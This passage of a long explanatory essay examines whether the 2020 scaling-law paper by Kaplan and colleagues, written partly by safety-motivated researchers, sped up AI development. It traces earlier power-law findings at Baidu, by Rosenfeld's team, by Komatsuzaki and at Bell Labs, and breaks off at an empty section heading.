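# The 2020 Scaling-Law Work by AI Safety Researchers: Did It Change the Course of AI, and Was It Worth It?

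## What scaling laws are and what the dispute is about

Neural scaling laws are equations, found by experiment, that predict how a neural network's error falls as the network, its training data and the computing power used to train it grow. The best-known ones come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a study of text-predicting models at OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later released ChatGPT. Several of its ten authors feared what advanced AI might do, and several left soon afterwards to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's chief rivals. People who share their fear still disagree about whether the paper sped up the development of advanced AI, and whether it did enough good to make up for that.

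### Training, loss and compute

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. The 16.2 billion words that Kaplan and colleagues collected came to 22.9 billion tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Researchers measure a model's size by its number of parameters.

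A model starts training with random parameters, so its first predictions are useless. The training program runs a batch of passages through the model, compares the predictions with the actual next tokens, works out which small change to each parameter would have improved the predictions, and makes all these changes at once. It then repeats this step with another batch. Kaplan and colleagues trained their models for 250,000 steps by default, each on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens.

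The loss measures how bad the predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and about 3 if it was one in twenty. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8. Researchers average the loss over text that they kept out of the training data, so that a model cannot do well merely by memorizing.

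Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that the whole process takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). To make a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out the corrections costs about four operations more. Hence the rule of thumb in the 2020 paper:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰), or 1.2 × 10²⁰, FLOP. The same amount of compute could train a model twice as large on half as much text. Compute allocation is the choice between such combinations, and a laboratory with a large budget can waste a lot of money by choosing badly.

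### The general formula

Most scaling laws are power laws, or close relatives of them:

error = a × (scale)^(−b)

Here "scale" may stand for parameters, tokens or training compute. The constant *a* fixes the general level of the error. The exponent *b* fixes how fast the error falls: multiply the scale by some factor, and the error always shrinks by the same proportion, wherever one starts. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

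log(error) = log(a) − b × log(scale)

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −b. So if a researcher plots the results on axes where each equal step means a multiplication by ten, a power law shows up as points along a ruler's edge.

Suppose a hypothetical laboratory trains a model of one million parameters and measures a loss of 4.00. At ten million parameters the loss is 3.20, and at 100 million it is 2.56. Each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by 0.8, which makes *b* about 0.097 and *a* about 15.3. The laboratory can extend the line to predict a loss of 2.05 at one billion parameters and 1.64 at ten billion, without training either model. The gains shrink in absolute terms (0.80, then 0.64, then 0.51), and the laboratory can calculate in advance that halving the loss requires a model nearly 1,300 times larger. Real slopes can be shallower. In the 2020 paper, doubling the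 parameters cuts the loss by about 5 percent.

The formula holds only while nothing else runs short. Dario Amodei, who guided the 2020 project and now runs Anthropic, compares model size, data and training to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, which stops when one of them runs out (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Lex Fridman Podcast, 2024). The formula also doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of their data but noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. In *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) wrote that the loss of very large models falls more slowly than the power law predicts. They split the loss into three parts and argued, from 32 models, that only the part that depends on how high the model ranks the right token follows a power law. That part makes up less of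 the total as models grow, which would explain the slowdown. The evidence for this explanation is modest. With all the models pooled, on text from Wikipedia, the new law accounts for 86 percent of the variation, compared with 84 percent for the old one.

There is no settled explanation for the power law. Amodei guesses, in what he calls pure speculation, that language contains a few very common patterns and a long, smooth tail of rarer ones, and that a larger network captures more of the tail.

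Scaling laws are also easy to confuse with the scaling hypothesis, the much bolder belief that larger networks and more data will lead to general intelligence. A scaling law concerns the loss. If the loss in the invented example falls from 2.56 to 2.05, we still do not know whether the better model can add two numbers or write a working program. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) describes the laws as "really more of an observation". That description roughly fits the equations, but many people have inferred much more from them.

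### The two questions

The dispute is about whether the 2020 work changed the course of the field, and whether its benefits for safety outweighed the investment in more capable AI that it encouraged.

Both questions are about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person, paper or decision. For the first question, impact is most naturally measured as a speed-up, the time by which an event came earlier than it otherwise would have. If a laboratory released a model in June, and without a certain paper a rival would have released its equal the following March, the paper's speed-up for that event is nine months. Citations and testimonials do not measure this. Everyone in a field may read a paper and act on it, and the speed-up may still be only a few weeks because somebody else had the same unpublished result. The speed-up also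 depends on the event. A paper might bring one generation of models forward by a year but a later generation by hardly any time, because the later one had to wait for better chips anyway.

People on both sides tend to forget that whether the work was worth it depends on whether it changed the course of AI. If the power laws were about to come out anyway, the 2020 authors did little harm by publishing them, but they also deserve little credit for the forecasts and safety rules that others later built on them. Dismissing the harms as inevitable while counting the benefits in full requires showing that the two came from different acts, some of which other people were more likely to have done themselves.

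### Four acts that the dispute runs together

A researcher can notice that error falls smoothly with scale without measuring the trend or fitting an equation to it. Amodei noticed the pattern in late 2014 while working on speech recognition at the Chinese search company Baidu, but he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he "didn't measure things precisely in those days". His Baidu colleagues measured it in a 2017 study.

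To use the pattern to allocate compute, a researcher also has to vary model size, data and length of training against one another and find which mixture gives the lowest loss for a given budget. Kaplan and colleagues did this for language models and concluded that most of any increase in the budget should go into larger models. Yan and colleagues make the same distinction, citing the 2017 study for early evidence of predictable scaling and the 2020 paper for the first systematic treatment in language modeling and for rules of allocation. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that he and the colleagues who later founded Anthropic were among the first to recognize the scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020. His claim is plausible if it refers to the allocation rule, but much weaker if it refers only to the observation that scaling is predictable.

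Publishing is a separate decision, since a laboratory can find a scaling law and use it without telling anyone. *Just pivot to AI*, a post on the forum of the effective altruism movement (whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and often worry about AI), argues bluntly for silence: while the scaling hypothesis was still a secret, anything that risked convincing more people of it was "extremely risky" and unethical. It concedes that less formal versions of the hypothesis were known well before 2019, so it is unclear how much of it was still secret. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), the blogger henryaj uses a well-known precedent for silence from physics. Leo Szilard saw that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb, and at first he withheld the idea and urged colleagues to do the same. He pressed the United States to build the weapon only when he believed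 that Germany was building one.

Finally, someone has to act on the law by paying for a very large training run. OpenAI did so with GPT-3, a language model that, according to Big Technology, took 50 to 60 percent of the company's computing power and tens of millions of dollars. A published equation may help justify that spending, but it is not strictly necessary. Amodei says he became convinced of scaling sometime between 2014 and 2017, years before the paper.

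henryaj's version of the charge merges the finding, its use as a guide to spending, and the spending itself. He writes that a small group of effective altruists worked out the scaling laws early, and that this "derisked" training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which no one would otherwise have wanted to fund. Each of the three acts would need a separate counterfactual, and he admits that the counterfactual is unknown.

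### Who counts as a safety-motivated researcher

The dispute is sharp because of who did the work. Here, a safety-motivated researcher is someone who, at the time, chose or justified the work largely out of concern about the risks of advanced AI. This excludes people who found their reasons afterwards. It also makes the label hard to apply, especially to Amodei, the person critics apply it to most often.

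In October 2013 Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford, joined a discussion of strategy at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit focused on the dangers of superhuman AI. According to MIRI's published summary (2014), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher there, gave the example of an AI that is built to make people happy, measures its success by counting smiles, and ends up covering the universe with smiling faces. Amodei found that class of failures implausible. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he also doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous just because it relied on perceptual systems nobody could understand.

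About a year later Amodei joined Baidu. He told Big Technology that he turned to AI because biology had come to seem too complex for unaided human researchers, and that the smooth trends in speech recognition then greatly impressed him. Big Technology reports that his interest in safety grew after that, at his next employer, Google. But in an early interview with Conn (2016), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, he traced his interest to the brittleness of systems he had worked on, such as speech recognizers that did well on unaccented American speech and terribly on accents. He added that he had known the warnings of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom for a while and found them thought-provoking. By July 2017, when he spoke to Wiblin (2017) in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, he was at OpenAI and described safety as his main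 work. He was not trying to slow AI down, and thought that, if anything, his work might speed it up "a little bit".

The early observation at Baidu does not meet the definition of work by a safety-motivated researcher. Amodei had encountered the arguments about risk, but he disagreed with some of them and had entered the field for other reasons. The worry that shaped his career came after the finding. The case for applying the label to him in January 2020 is far better, although the introduction to the 2020 paper presents language as a natural domain for studying AI and does not mention risk. Jared Kaplan, who led the work with Sam McCandlish, is harder to place. In a conversation among the founders that Anthropic recorded, he says that he left physics because he "got bored" and wanted to spend more time with his friends. He may well have been half joking, and people can have several motives.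 It would be rash to infer a motive for the whole paper from its list of authors, and the label fits a particular piece of work at a particular date better than it fits a person.

### The main positions

Some think large language models would have arrived at nearly the same time without the scaling-law work, because computing power was getting cheaper and others had seen the same trends. *The AI people have been right a lot* makes the broader claim that AI would have developed "pretty similarly" without the safety movement. Others, including henryaj, think people who feared a dangerous race helped start it by giving investors and rival laboratories a reason to spend sums that nobody had been eager to spend before. A third group accepts that there was some speed-up but thinks the work also let governments, companies and safety researchers see more capable systems coming and gave them longer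 to prepare.

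## Baidu's speech laboratory, 2014 to 2017

In 2014 Baidu gave Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher and Stanford professor, a $100 million budget to research and deploy AI. Ng's Silicon Valley AI Lab, in Sunnyvale, California, worked on speech recognition. Dario Amodei applied to join from Stanford, where he was studying proteins in and around tumors. According to Kantrowitz (2025), in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, the team was unsure how to judge an applicant from biology until Greg Diamos, one of its early members, read some of Amodei's code and urged the others to hire him. Amodei started in November 2014.

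Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that a postdoc has to come up with an idea that seems clever and new, whereas Baidu wanted the best speech recognizer it could get and had plenty of recordings and GPUs (the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training). So he tried adding layers to the network, training it for longer, and adding new recordings so that the old ones were repeated less often. The results followed very consistent patterns. He calls this "beginner's luck", and says that he did not know the patterns were unusual and did not think about them beyond speech.

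Diamos instead credits Jesse Engel, a materials scientist at the lab. In Nutanix's podcast *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers* (2024), he recalls that Engel ran sweeps over all the system's settings, training it repeatedly with different values. One sweep produced a plot in which the system improved with more data and a larger model, along a curve simple enough to write as an equation. A poster from the time, Silicon Valley AI Lab's *Deep Speech 2*, supports him to some extent, because it lists Engel as one of its two presenters and includes an "approximate power law" for the amount of training audio. Both recollections may be accurate, since several people in one lab can easily run similar experiments, but the finding was not Amodei's alone.

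The team published the curve in *Deep Speech 2* (December 2015), a paper with 34 authors. Amodei's name comes first because the list is alphabetical, as Huxiu's *百度最狠前员工* ("Baidu's fiercest former employee", 2026) points out. The team drew random samples from about 12,000 hours of English speech, trained a network of 68 million parameters on each sample, and measured the word error rate, roughly the percentage of words the system gets wrong. The rate was 29.2 percent with 120 hours of training data, 13.8 percent with 1,200 hours, and 8.5 percent with 12,000 hours. Rates on noisy recordings were higher but fell similarly. The team described this as a power law in which every tenfold increase in data cuts the error by about 40 percent.

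That description is a little generous, because a true power law would have cut the error by the same share with each tenfold increase in data. The first increase cut it by 53 percent and the second by 39 percent, probably because the network stayed the same size and gradually ran out of capacity to learn from the extra data. In a separate test, the team enlarged one type of network from 18 million to 100 million parameters, and the error fell from 10.6 to 7.8 percent, but nobody fitted an equation to those numbers. A later account in Huxiu describes accuracy climbing along a smooth curve as model, data and computing power grew together, although the published experiments varied data and model size separately.

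### A year of trying to break the result

After Deep Speech 2 the lab grew, and Diamos took over a group of about 40 researchers. He set the group to find out whether the pattern in Engel's plot was real because, he told Nutanix, the plot was the most interesting thing he had seen. They spent about a year testing the pattern and found that it held in other speech models, then in image recognition, and then in language models, which speech recognizers of the day used "basically as a spell check".

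The resulting paper, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* by Hestness, Narang and colleagues, came out in December 2017, though Diamos remembers it as 2016. Diamos is one of its nine authors, but Amodei and Engel are not. According to Huxiu, Amodei had left Baidu at the end of 2015.

The study covered four domains: translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. For each one, Hestness and colleagues took a leading type of network and a large standard dataset. They shuffled the data and divided it into samples, starting with a tiny fraction, such as a thousandth, and roughly doubling the size each time. They set other data aside to test every model. On the smallest sample, they trained many versions of the network, with different numbers of layers and units, and kept the one with the lowest error. They used its size to estimate which sizes to try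 on the next sample, and repeated the search up to the largest sample they could manage. Plotting the lowest error at each sample size gave a learning curve for the whole family of models. The work took roughly 50 years of GPU time, and the longest single runs took six weeks.

Unlike the work behind the earlier speech curve, this study searched for the best network size for each amount of data. In translation, Hestness and colleagues also tried keeping the network's size fixed, at 17 million or 48 million parameters. The error fell steeply at first, with exponents of −0.36 and −0.30, but leveled off once the network reached its capacity. When they chose the best network for each amount of data, the straight part of the curve was longer and much shallower, with an exponent of about −0.128.

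The table gives the main exponents with a minus sign, as in the study. The last two columns follow from them by arithmetic.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Cut in error from doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating German into English | wrong tokens | −0.128 | 8.5% | 225 times as much |
| Predicting the next word | loss | −0.0656 | 4.4% | 39,000 times |
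| Predicting the next character | loss | −0.094 | 6.3% | 1,600 times |
| Recognizing speech | wrong characters | −0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | wrong first guesses | −0.309 | 19% | 9 times |

For the word models, doubling the data multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.0656), or 0.956, a cut of 4.4 percent. Halving the loss would require multiplying the data by 2^(1/0.0656), or roughly 39,000. The largest sample in this experiment was 40 percent of a collection of about a billion words, so halving the loss from there would take something like 15 trillion words, if the line stayed straight that far. The estimate is very sensitive to the exponent. In an appendix, Hestness and colleagues list −0.070 for one type of word model, which would reduce the factor from 39,000 to about 20,000.

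These exponents were a surprise, because theory mostly predicted −0.5 or −1. Hestness and colleagues proved the −0.5 for a toy case, a program that estimates how often a coin lands heads by counting. Four times as many flips halve its error. On real tasks, error fell far more slowly as data increased, and slowest of all on language. The team could not explain why. Diamos told Nutanix that he later found an explanation after consulting theorists, but he did not say what it was.

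Hestness and colleagues also found that better network designs lowered the learning curve without making it steeper. Among the word models, they compared LSTMs, which process a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward, with recurrent highway networks, which organize that memory differently. The two learning curves were almost parallel. In speech recognition, Deep Speech 2 and a rival design had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296. For the character models, changing the procedure that adjusts the parameters lowered the curve by about 5 percent and left the slope nearly unchanged. These results suggest that a better design brings a one-time gain, while more data keeps bringing gains for as long as the power law holds. They wrote that architecture research often depends on "unreliable epiphany", and they proposed data and computation as the lower-risk complement.

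The researchers also concluded that if the curves are parallel, a team can compare designs on small datasets, with less compute, and scale up only the best one. The datasets can't be too small, though, because the ImageNet models did no better than guessing with fewer than about 25 pictures per category.

### What was missing

Hestness and colleagues studied older types of network, not the Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017 and which nearly all later large language models use. Amodei told Patel that with an LSTM or another recurrent network "the slope would be different", because such networks struggle to use words from far back in a text. If he is right, Baidu's claim that design does not affect the slope holds only among the designs it compared.

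The study also did not give a law relating loss to training compute, although it contained most of what was needed to derive one. The size of the best word model grew in proportion to the data raised to the power 0.69, so ten times the data needed about five times the parameters. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so if each model reads its data once, compute grows as the data to the power 1.69, and loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.039. Doubling the compute would therefore cut the loss by 2.7 percent. A reader could have worked this out by hand in December 2017. Hestness and colleagues said that their curves might be used to project the compute needed for a given accuracy, and they recommended this to chip designers.

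The Baidu team asked which model gets the most out of a given amount of data. A laboratory with a fixed budget and more text than it can use has a different problem, which is how to divide its compute between model size and data. One option is to train a very large model and stop early, which Baidu's experiments did not test. Someone who treated the 0.69 as a rule for allocating compute would have increased data faster than model size, the reverse of what OpenAI's team concluded in the 2020 paper.

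Hestness and colleagues framed their work commercially. They began from the belief that larger training sets and models lead to better products, and they advised readers on debugging a model, deciding whether to collect more data, and choosing which chips to build. They were rather discouraging about language, writing that the small exponents meant language models would need "significantly more data to significantly improve accuracy". They thought the gains could be immense if someone found a way to make the curve steeper. One can accept their exponents and conclude instead that the improvement is reliable and that the thing to do is buy much more data and computing power.

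In 2024, Diamos described the discovery as "a repeatable recipe for intelligence" and said that the group had understood the implications. Nothing in the paper suggests this. Perhaps the authors left out their larger hopes, or perhaps the success of ChatGPT had changed his memory of what they expected.

### Why little followed

By the time the study appeared, the lab that had produced it was gone or nearly gone. The Chinese journalist Cheng Yanjing (2026) gives the fullest account in *Anthropic创始人，到底在“百度”经历了什么？* ("What did Anthropic's founder actually go through at Baidu?"). Baidu's search division had its own speech team under the engineer Jia Lei, with recordings from real users that the Silicon Valley lab could not get. The two teams competed in an internal test, and Jia's won narrowly. Then, according to rumor inside the company, Ng complained to senior management that the other team's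 data had problems. Baidu put Jia's team under Ng, and Jia left. Even so, Deep Speech never replaced the older system on a large scale. Ng resigned in March 2017, and a few months later Baidu merged the Silicon Valley lab into its self-driving unit and other departments.

Kantrowitz similarly describes turf battles, followed by interference from powerful people in China and an exodus of talent. He places the collapse around the time of the dinner that led to OpenAI's founding, which is hard to reconcile with Cheng's dates and with Diamos's memory that the group grew after Deep Speech 2. Cheng's chronology fits the rest of the record better. It places the study's release nine months after Ng's departure, when its authors no longer had a patron who might have paid for a much larger experiment.

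Baidu announced the result publicly, and even ETF Trends, a website for investors in exchange-traded funds, reposted the announcement. In March 2018 a computing blogger summarized the study, *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically*, and called it "really wonderful". The blogger thought it might affect company strategy and took practical advice from it: find a model that suits the problem before scaling up, and use the power law to estimate whether collecting more data is worth the money. The blogger originally wrote of an "exponential path of improvement", but corrected the post after a reader objected that a power law means the opposite, with each further gain harder to achieve than the last.

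*OWLS* (2025), a study of multilingual speech recognition and translation, puts the Baidu study first in its list of earlier work on predictable scaling. It also reports power laws for word error rate against model size and training compute, which supply some of the speech results missing from the Baidu study.

After the authors dispersed, Diamos co-founded MLCommons, an industry body, and Lamini, an AI company. Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou went to Google, where they co-wrote the 2019 paper on T5, a large language model. Heewoo Jun went to OpenAI and co-wrote its follow-up to the 2020 paper, extending the scaling laws to images, video and mathematics. By 2020, then, both Google and OpenAI employed people who had measured power laws themselves, though this does not prove that the Baidu study influenced either project.

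### Was OpenAI's work replaceable?

In November 2024 Amodei described his Baidu experiments on the Lex Fridman Podcast, which revived an argument over who discovered scaling laws first. Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China’s Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?* reports that some people took his remarks as a sign that China had explored the idea before the United States. That claim is weak, because the work was done with Chinese money but in California, under a Stanford professor. It remains popular, however. When Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, Huxiu traced the company's value to an intuition Amodei had formed at Baidu.

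Baidu measured and published power laws for neural language models about two years before OpenAI did, but it was not ahead of OpenAI in working out how to divide a compute budget.

Baidu published the finding first, but that does not show that OpenAI's work was replaceable. When two groups make the same discovery within a few years of each other, historians of science often infer that it would have been made without either one. That inference depends on the groups being independent, and these two were not, because Amodei worked at both. Diamos told Nutanix that Amodei in particular "really got it" and carried the idea into GPT-2, the 2019 language model that preceded GPT-3.

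Nor did everything depend on Amodei. The 2017 study came out two years after he had left, and he was not an author. He also gives Baidu a smaller role than Diamos does. He told Patel that he had assumed the pattern was peculiar to speech until he met Ilya Sutskever, shortly before Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, who told him that the models "just want to learn". After that he saw the same pattern in robotics and in the video game Dota. GPT-1, an early model by his OpenAI colleague Alec Radford, convinced him about language, and he says in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023) that GPT-2 gave him confidence that scaling would continue to work.

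Sutskever had not learned this at Baidu, though he could have ended up there. Cheng reports that Baidu and Google bid against each other for the small company Sutskever had formed with his former teacher, Geoffrey Hinton, until the price reached $44 million. Hinton then chose Google, explaining that a back injury made regular travel to China difficult. Because Sutskever seems to have come to believe in scale independently, his belief is better evidence than the Baidu study that others would have reached the same view.

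The two years between the papers are evidence on the other side. From December 2017 anyone could read that language models improve predictably with data, yet neither Diamos nor Amodei describes a large training run that the study prompted. Publication was apparently not enough. Somebody with a large enough budget also had to believe that the curve mattered for more than speech recognition and product planning. On this view, Amodei and his OpenAI colleagues were easier to replace as discoverers than as people willing to spend money on the discovery. I would not give the delay too much weight, though, because Transformers were new and the team best placed to follow up the study had just lost its laboratory.

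None of this early work came out of worry about AI. According to Kantrowitz, Amodei became interested in safety later, at Google. Hestness and colleagues gave products and hardware as the reasons for their work. If everyone who feared advanced AI had stayed out of the field, Deep Speech 2 and the 2017 study would very probably have appeared when they did, and the power law for language models would still have been public by the end of 2017. The rule for dividing a compute budget, and the decision to spend most of a company's computing power on one model, are much less certain.

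## The 2019 study by Rosenfeld and colleagues, and older learning curves

Baidu's learning curves describe only the best network for each amount of data. In September 2019, four months before OpenAI's paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues published a single equation that also covers networks of other sizes, in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*. The four researchers listed affiliations with MIT, Harvard, York University, Tel Aviv University and a start-up, but none with Baidu or OpenAI.

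### One equation for model size and data

The team started from two regularities. If the dataset stays the same while the network grows, the error falls roughly as a power law and then levels off, at a height that depends on the amount of data. If the network stays the same while the data grows, the same thing happens, as Baidu's team had found in translation, at a height that depends on the size of the network. The simplest formula with both properties is a sum:

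s = a × n^(−α) + b × m^(−β) + c

Here *n* is the amount of data and *m* is the number of parameters. The first term is the penalty for having too little data, the second is the penalty for having too small a network, and *c* is a floor that neither more data nor a larger network can lower. Suppose the three terms are 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. An infinitely large network would remove only the second term, lowering the total from 1.8 to 1.4, and any further progress would have to come from more data.

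The sum fails for tiny networks and datasets, because it grows without limit as *m* or *n* approaches zero, while a real network does no worse than guessing. So the team bent the curve at the top:

error = g × s / √(s² + η²)

where *g* is the error from guessing and *η* sets the point at which the network starts to do better than that. When *s* is large, the error is close to *g*. When *s* is small, the error is nearly proportional to *s*, and the power laws show through. Rosenfeld and colleagues admitted that they chose this bend for convenience, and they did not claim to have found the true law.

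### Predicting large networks from small ones

They tested the equation on six collections of images and three of text. The image collections ranged from ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs, to a set of 5,640 textures. The text collections were a small set of news articles and two sets of Wikipedia articles, the larger being WikiText-103, with 100 million words. For each collection, they trained networks at 42 to 49 combinations of network size and data size, mostly varying network size by making the same network narrower or wider. They kept all other settings fixed, so they did not need the search for the best network that took so much computation in the Baidu study.

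The equation fitted the full set of combinations well, as a formula with five or six adjustable numbers ought to when there are only 40-odd smooth points. Extrapolation was a harder test. On ImageNet, the team fitted the equation only to networks with at most a sixteenth of the full 25.5 million parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the photographs. They then predicted the error of the combinations that were larger in both respects. The predictions were off by 4.5 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7 percent. In the same test on WikiText-103, they were off by 0.5 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percent.

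These results are good, but the test was small: the grid of sizes leaves only six larger combinations to predict on each dataset. The standard deviation is a better guide than the average error, because overshoots and undershoots can cancel in the average. The method also failed where the small networks were still close to guessing, as they were on the textures, pictures of aircraft and stills from videos of human actions.

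### What the 2020 paper added

Kaplan and colleagues also fitted one equation in model size and data size, though theirs has no lower limit on the loss. In their section on related work, they call the 2019 study "very recent" and say that it "fits an ansatz similar to ours" (an ansatz is a trial form for an equation). They add in a footnote that the study appeared after their own work was complete. The two papers differ mainly in scale and in their treatment of training compute.

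| | Rosenfeld and colleagues | Kaplan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | images and text | text |
| Largest language model | 41 million parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Largest language model compared with smallest | about 4,000 times | about 2 million times |
| Largest text collection | 100 million words | 16.2 billion words |
| Largest sample of it compared with smallest | 32 times | about 1,000 times |
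| Loss against training compute | not measured | measured across eight powers of ten |
| Compute allocation | a formula, not tested | a rule, checked by experiment |

In their closing discussion, Rosenfeld and colleagues sketched how to allocate compute. They posed the problem of minimizing *m* × *n*, and with it the training compute, while keeping the error constant. They did not solve it, but the solution takes only a few lines. Compute is lowest when α × a × n^(−α) equals β × b × m^(−β), so the data should grow in proportion to the network's size raised to the power β/α.

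For WikiText-103, the team's fit gave α = 0.74 and β = 0.56, which imply that a laboratory with ten times as much compute should make its model 3.7 times larger and use 2.7 times as much text. The exponents for the other two text datasets, on which the team trained an older type of network, imply a model 5.1 or 6.6 times larger. OpenAI's figure of 5.4 is within that range. Anyone could have derived an allocation rule from the 2019 paper, but it would have depended so much on the choice of dataset that it would have been a poor basis for an expensive training run.

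### Older learning curves

Researchers have used power laws fitted to small experiments to decide on large ones since at least 1993, when Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at Bell Labs published *Learning Curves*. They wanted to choose between networks for reading handwritten digits without training every candidate on the full database. Picking the network that does best on a small sample is risky, because the one that leads with 10,000 examples may trail with 50,000. They therefore modeled the test error as a + b/l^α, where *l* is the number of training examples. The 2019 formula adds a term for model size.

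To find the three unknowns, they also used the error on the training examples, which rises toward the same limit *a* that the test error falls toward. If the two curves are mirror images, their sum is constant at 2*a*, and their difference is a pure power law, which is easy to extend. The team applied this to a new version of LeNet, a well-known digit-reading network, to decide whether three weeks of training would be worthwhile. From three measurements, on samples of up to 12,000 digits, they predicted that after training on all 60,000, the new network would make less than half as many errors as the old one. They trained it, and the result agreed well with the prediction.

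Cortes and colleagues also noticed that the exponent was smaller on harder tasks, and noted that no theory explained this. Neither the 2019 study nor the 2020 paper mentions their work in its review of earlier research.

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Banko and Brill of Microsoft complained that researchers were still comparing language methods on a million words or less, although hundreds of billions were available online. They trained programs to choose between words that people often confuse, a task for which any well-edited text already contains the right answers. In a companion paper, they reported using a thousand times more training data than anyone had used for such a problem. Kaplan and colleagues cite Banko and Brill's work as an early case of a power law between performance and data.

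Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues at Google did something similar for images in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017). They pointed out that the largest common training set had stayed at about a million pictures for five years, while chips had become more powerful and networks larger. They trained on 300 million pictures with automatically generated labels, about a fifth of which were wrong. Performance rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling added about the same number of points. This can't continue indefinitely, because scores can't exceed 100 percent, but the curve had not flattened by 300 million pictures. Larger networks also gained more from the extra data. On one object-detection test, a 152-layer network gained 3 points and a 50-layer network gained 1.87. A training run took 50 GPUs about two months, and the team stopped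 after four of the ten passes through the data in the full schedule.

### An allocation rule from a single GPU

In June 2019, Aran Komatsuzaki, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology's School of Mathematics, posted *One Epoch Is All You Need*, the nearest forerunner of OpenAI's work on compute. He observed that laboratories were training language models on the same text dozens of times (100 times for the first GPT, by his count), although the internet offered practically unlimited fresh text. He compared ten passes through 45 million tokens with one pass through 450 million. The network trained only on fresh text needed 20,000 steps to match the other's best loss, which took 65,000.

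On fresh text, the loss fell as a power law over much of the training run, with an exponent of about −0.067, almost the same as Baidu's figure for word models. Komatsuzaki then asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger network and more steps. To find which network had the lowest loss at each level of compute, he trained networks of 18, 45 and 128 million parameters and shifted their curves to account for the compute used per step. The 45-million-parameter network was best between 12,000 and 84,000 steps. From the points where the curves crossed, he calculated that the best ratio was between 1.8 and 11.5 tokens per parameter, and he settled on 5.

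Under this rule, a laboratory with 100 times more compute should make both the model and the text ten times larger. The evidence was thin, because Komatsuzaki tested only three network sizes on a single GPU, and he assumed that the best ratio is the same at every scale, which his experiments could not establish. But he had asked the same question as OpenAI seven months before it published its results, and Kaplan and colleagues note "some parallels" with his work. In his paper, he thanks Łukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the Transformer, for feedback, so at least one prominent researcher had seen the idea.

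### What a near-simultaneous finding proves

Sociologists of science call a discovery that several people make independently a multiple, and one that only a single person or group makes a singleton. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton mentions a list of some 150 multiples that two colleagues had compiled in 1922, and remarks that people had kept rediscovering the idea of multiple discovery itself. He wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the problem. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog at the University of Turku, quotes a stronger claim from his earlier *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so singletons are the ones that need a special explanation.

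The stronger claim is hard to test, because a believer can say of any discovery made only once that someone else would have made it later. According to a review in the London Review of Books, Merton's argument is that if Darwin had not got there first, someone else would have, and Alfred Russel Wallace very nearly did. The case of the scaling equation does not depend on this general argument, because the equation was in fact discovered twice.

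The 2019 study is also better evidence than the Baidu study that the equation would have existed without OpenAI, because Amodei connects Baidu with OpenAI and no member of Rosenfeld's team has such a connection. The two teams' accounts differ on how independent OpenAI's work was. Kaplan and colleagues say that they had finished before the other paper appeared, whereas Rosenfeld writes in his doctoral thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), that OpenAI presented very similar results "following our work". That may mean only that OpenAI published later. In any case, what matters here is whether Rosenfeld's team needed OpenAI, and they can hardly have relied on the 2020 paper, because they published first. Both teams knew the Baidu study, which may be why they reached similar equations within months of each other. But Baidu's work had nothing to do with fears about AI, so its influence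 does not make the equation depend on safety-motivated researchers.

The 2020 paper therefore did not speed up the discovery of the equation itself, but it did speed up the arrival of evidence that the equation holds for large language models. Someone could accept Rosenfeld's results at 41 million parameters and reasonably doubt that the trend would continue to a billion, and his team could not have settled the question with models of that size. The speed-up for the compute rule lies in between. Komatsuzaki had a version of the rule, and another group with more GPUs could have checked it within a year or two, although there is no record of one that was about to.

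A multiple discovery also doesn't show that anyone else would have acted on it. By 2019, Merton's three conditions for such a discovery, knowledge, tools and attention, were in place for the equation. But neither the Baidu study nor any of the 2019 work had the backing of someone able and willing to spend millions of dollars on a training run.

### What Rosenfeld's group did next

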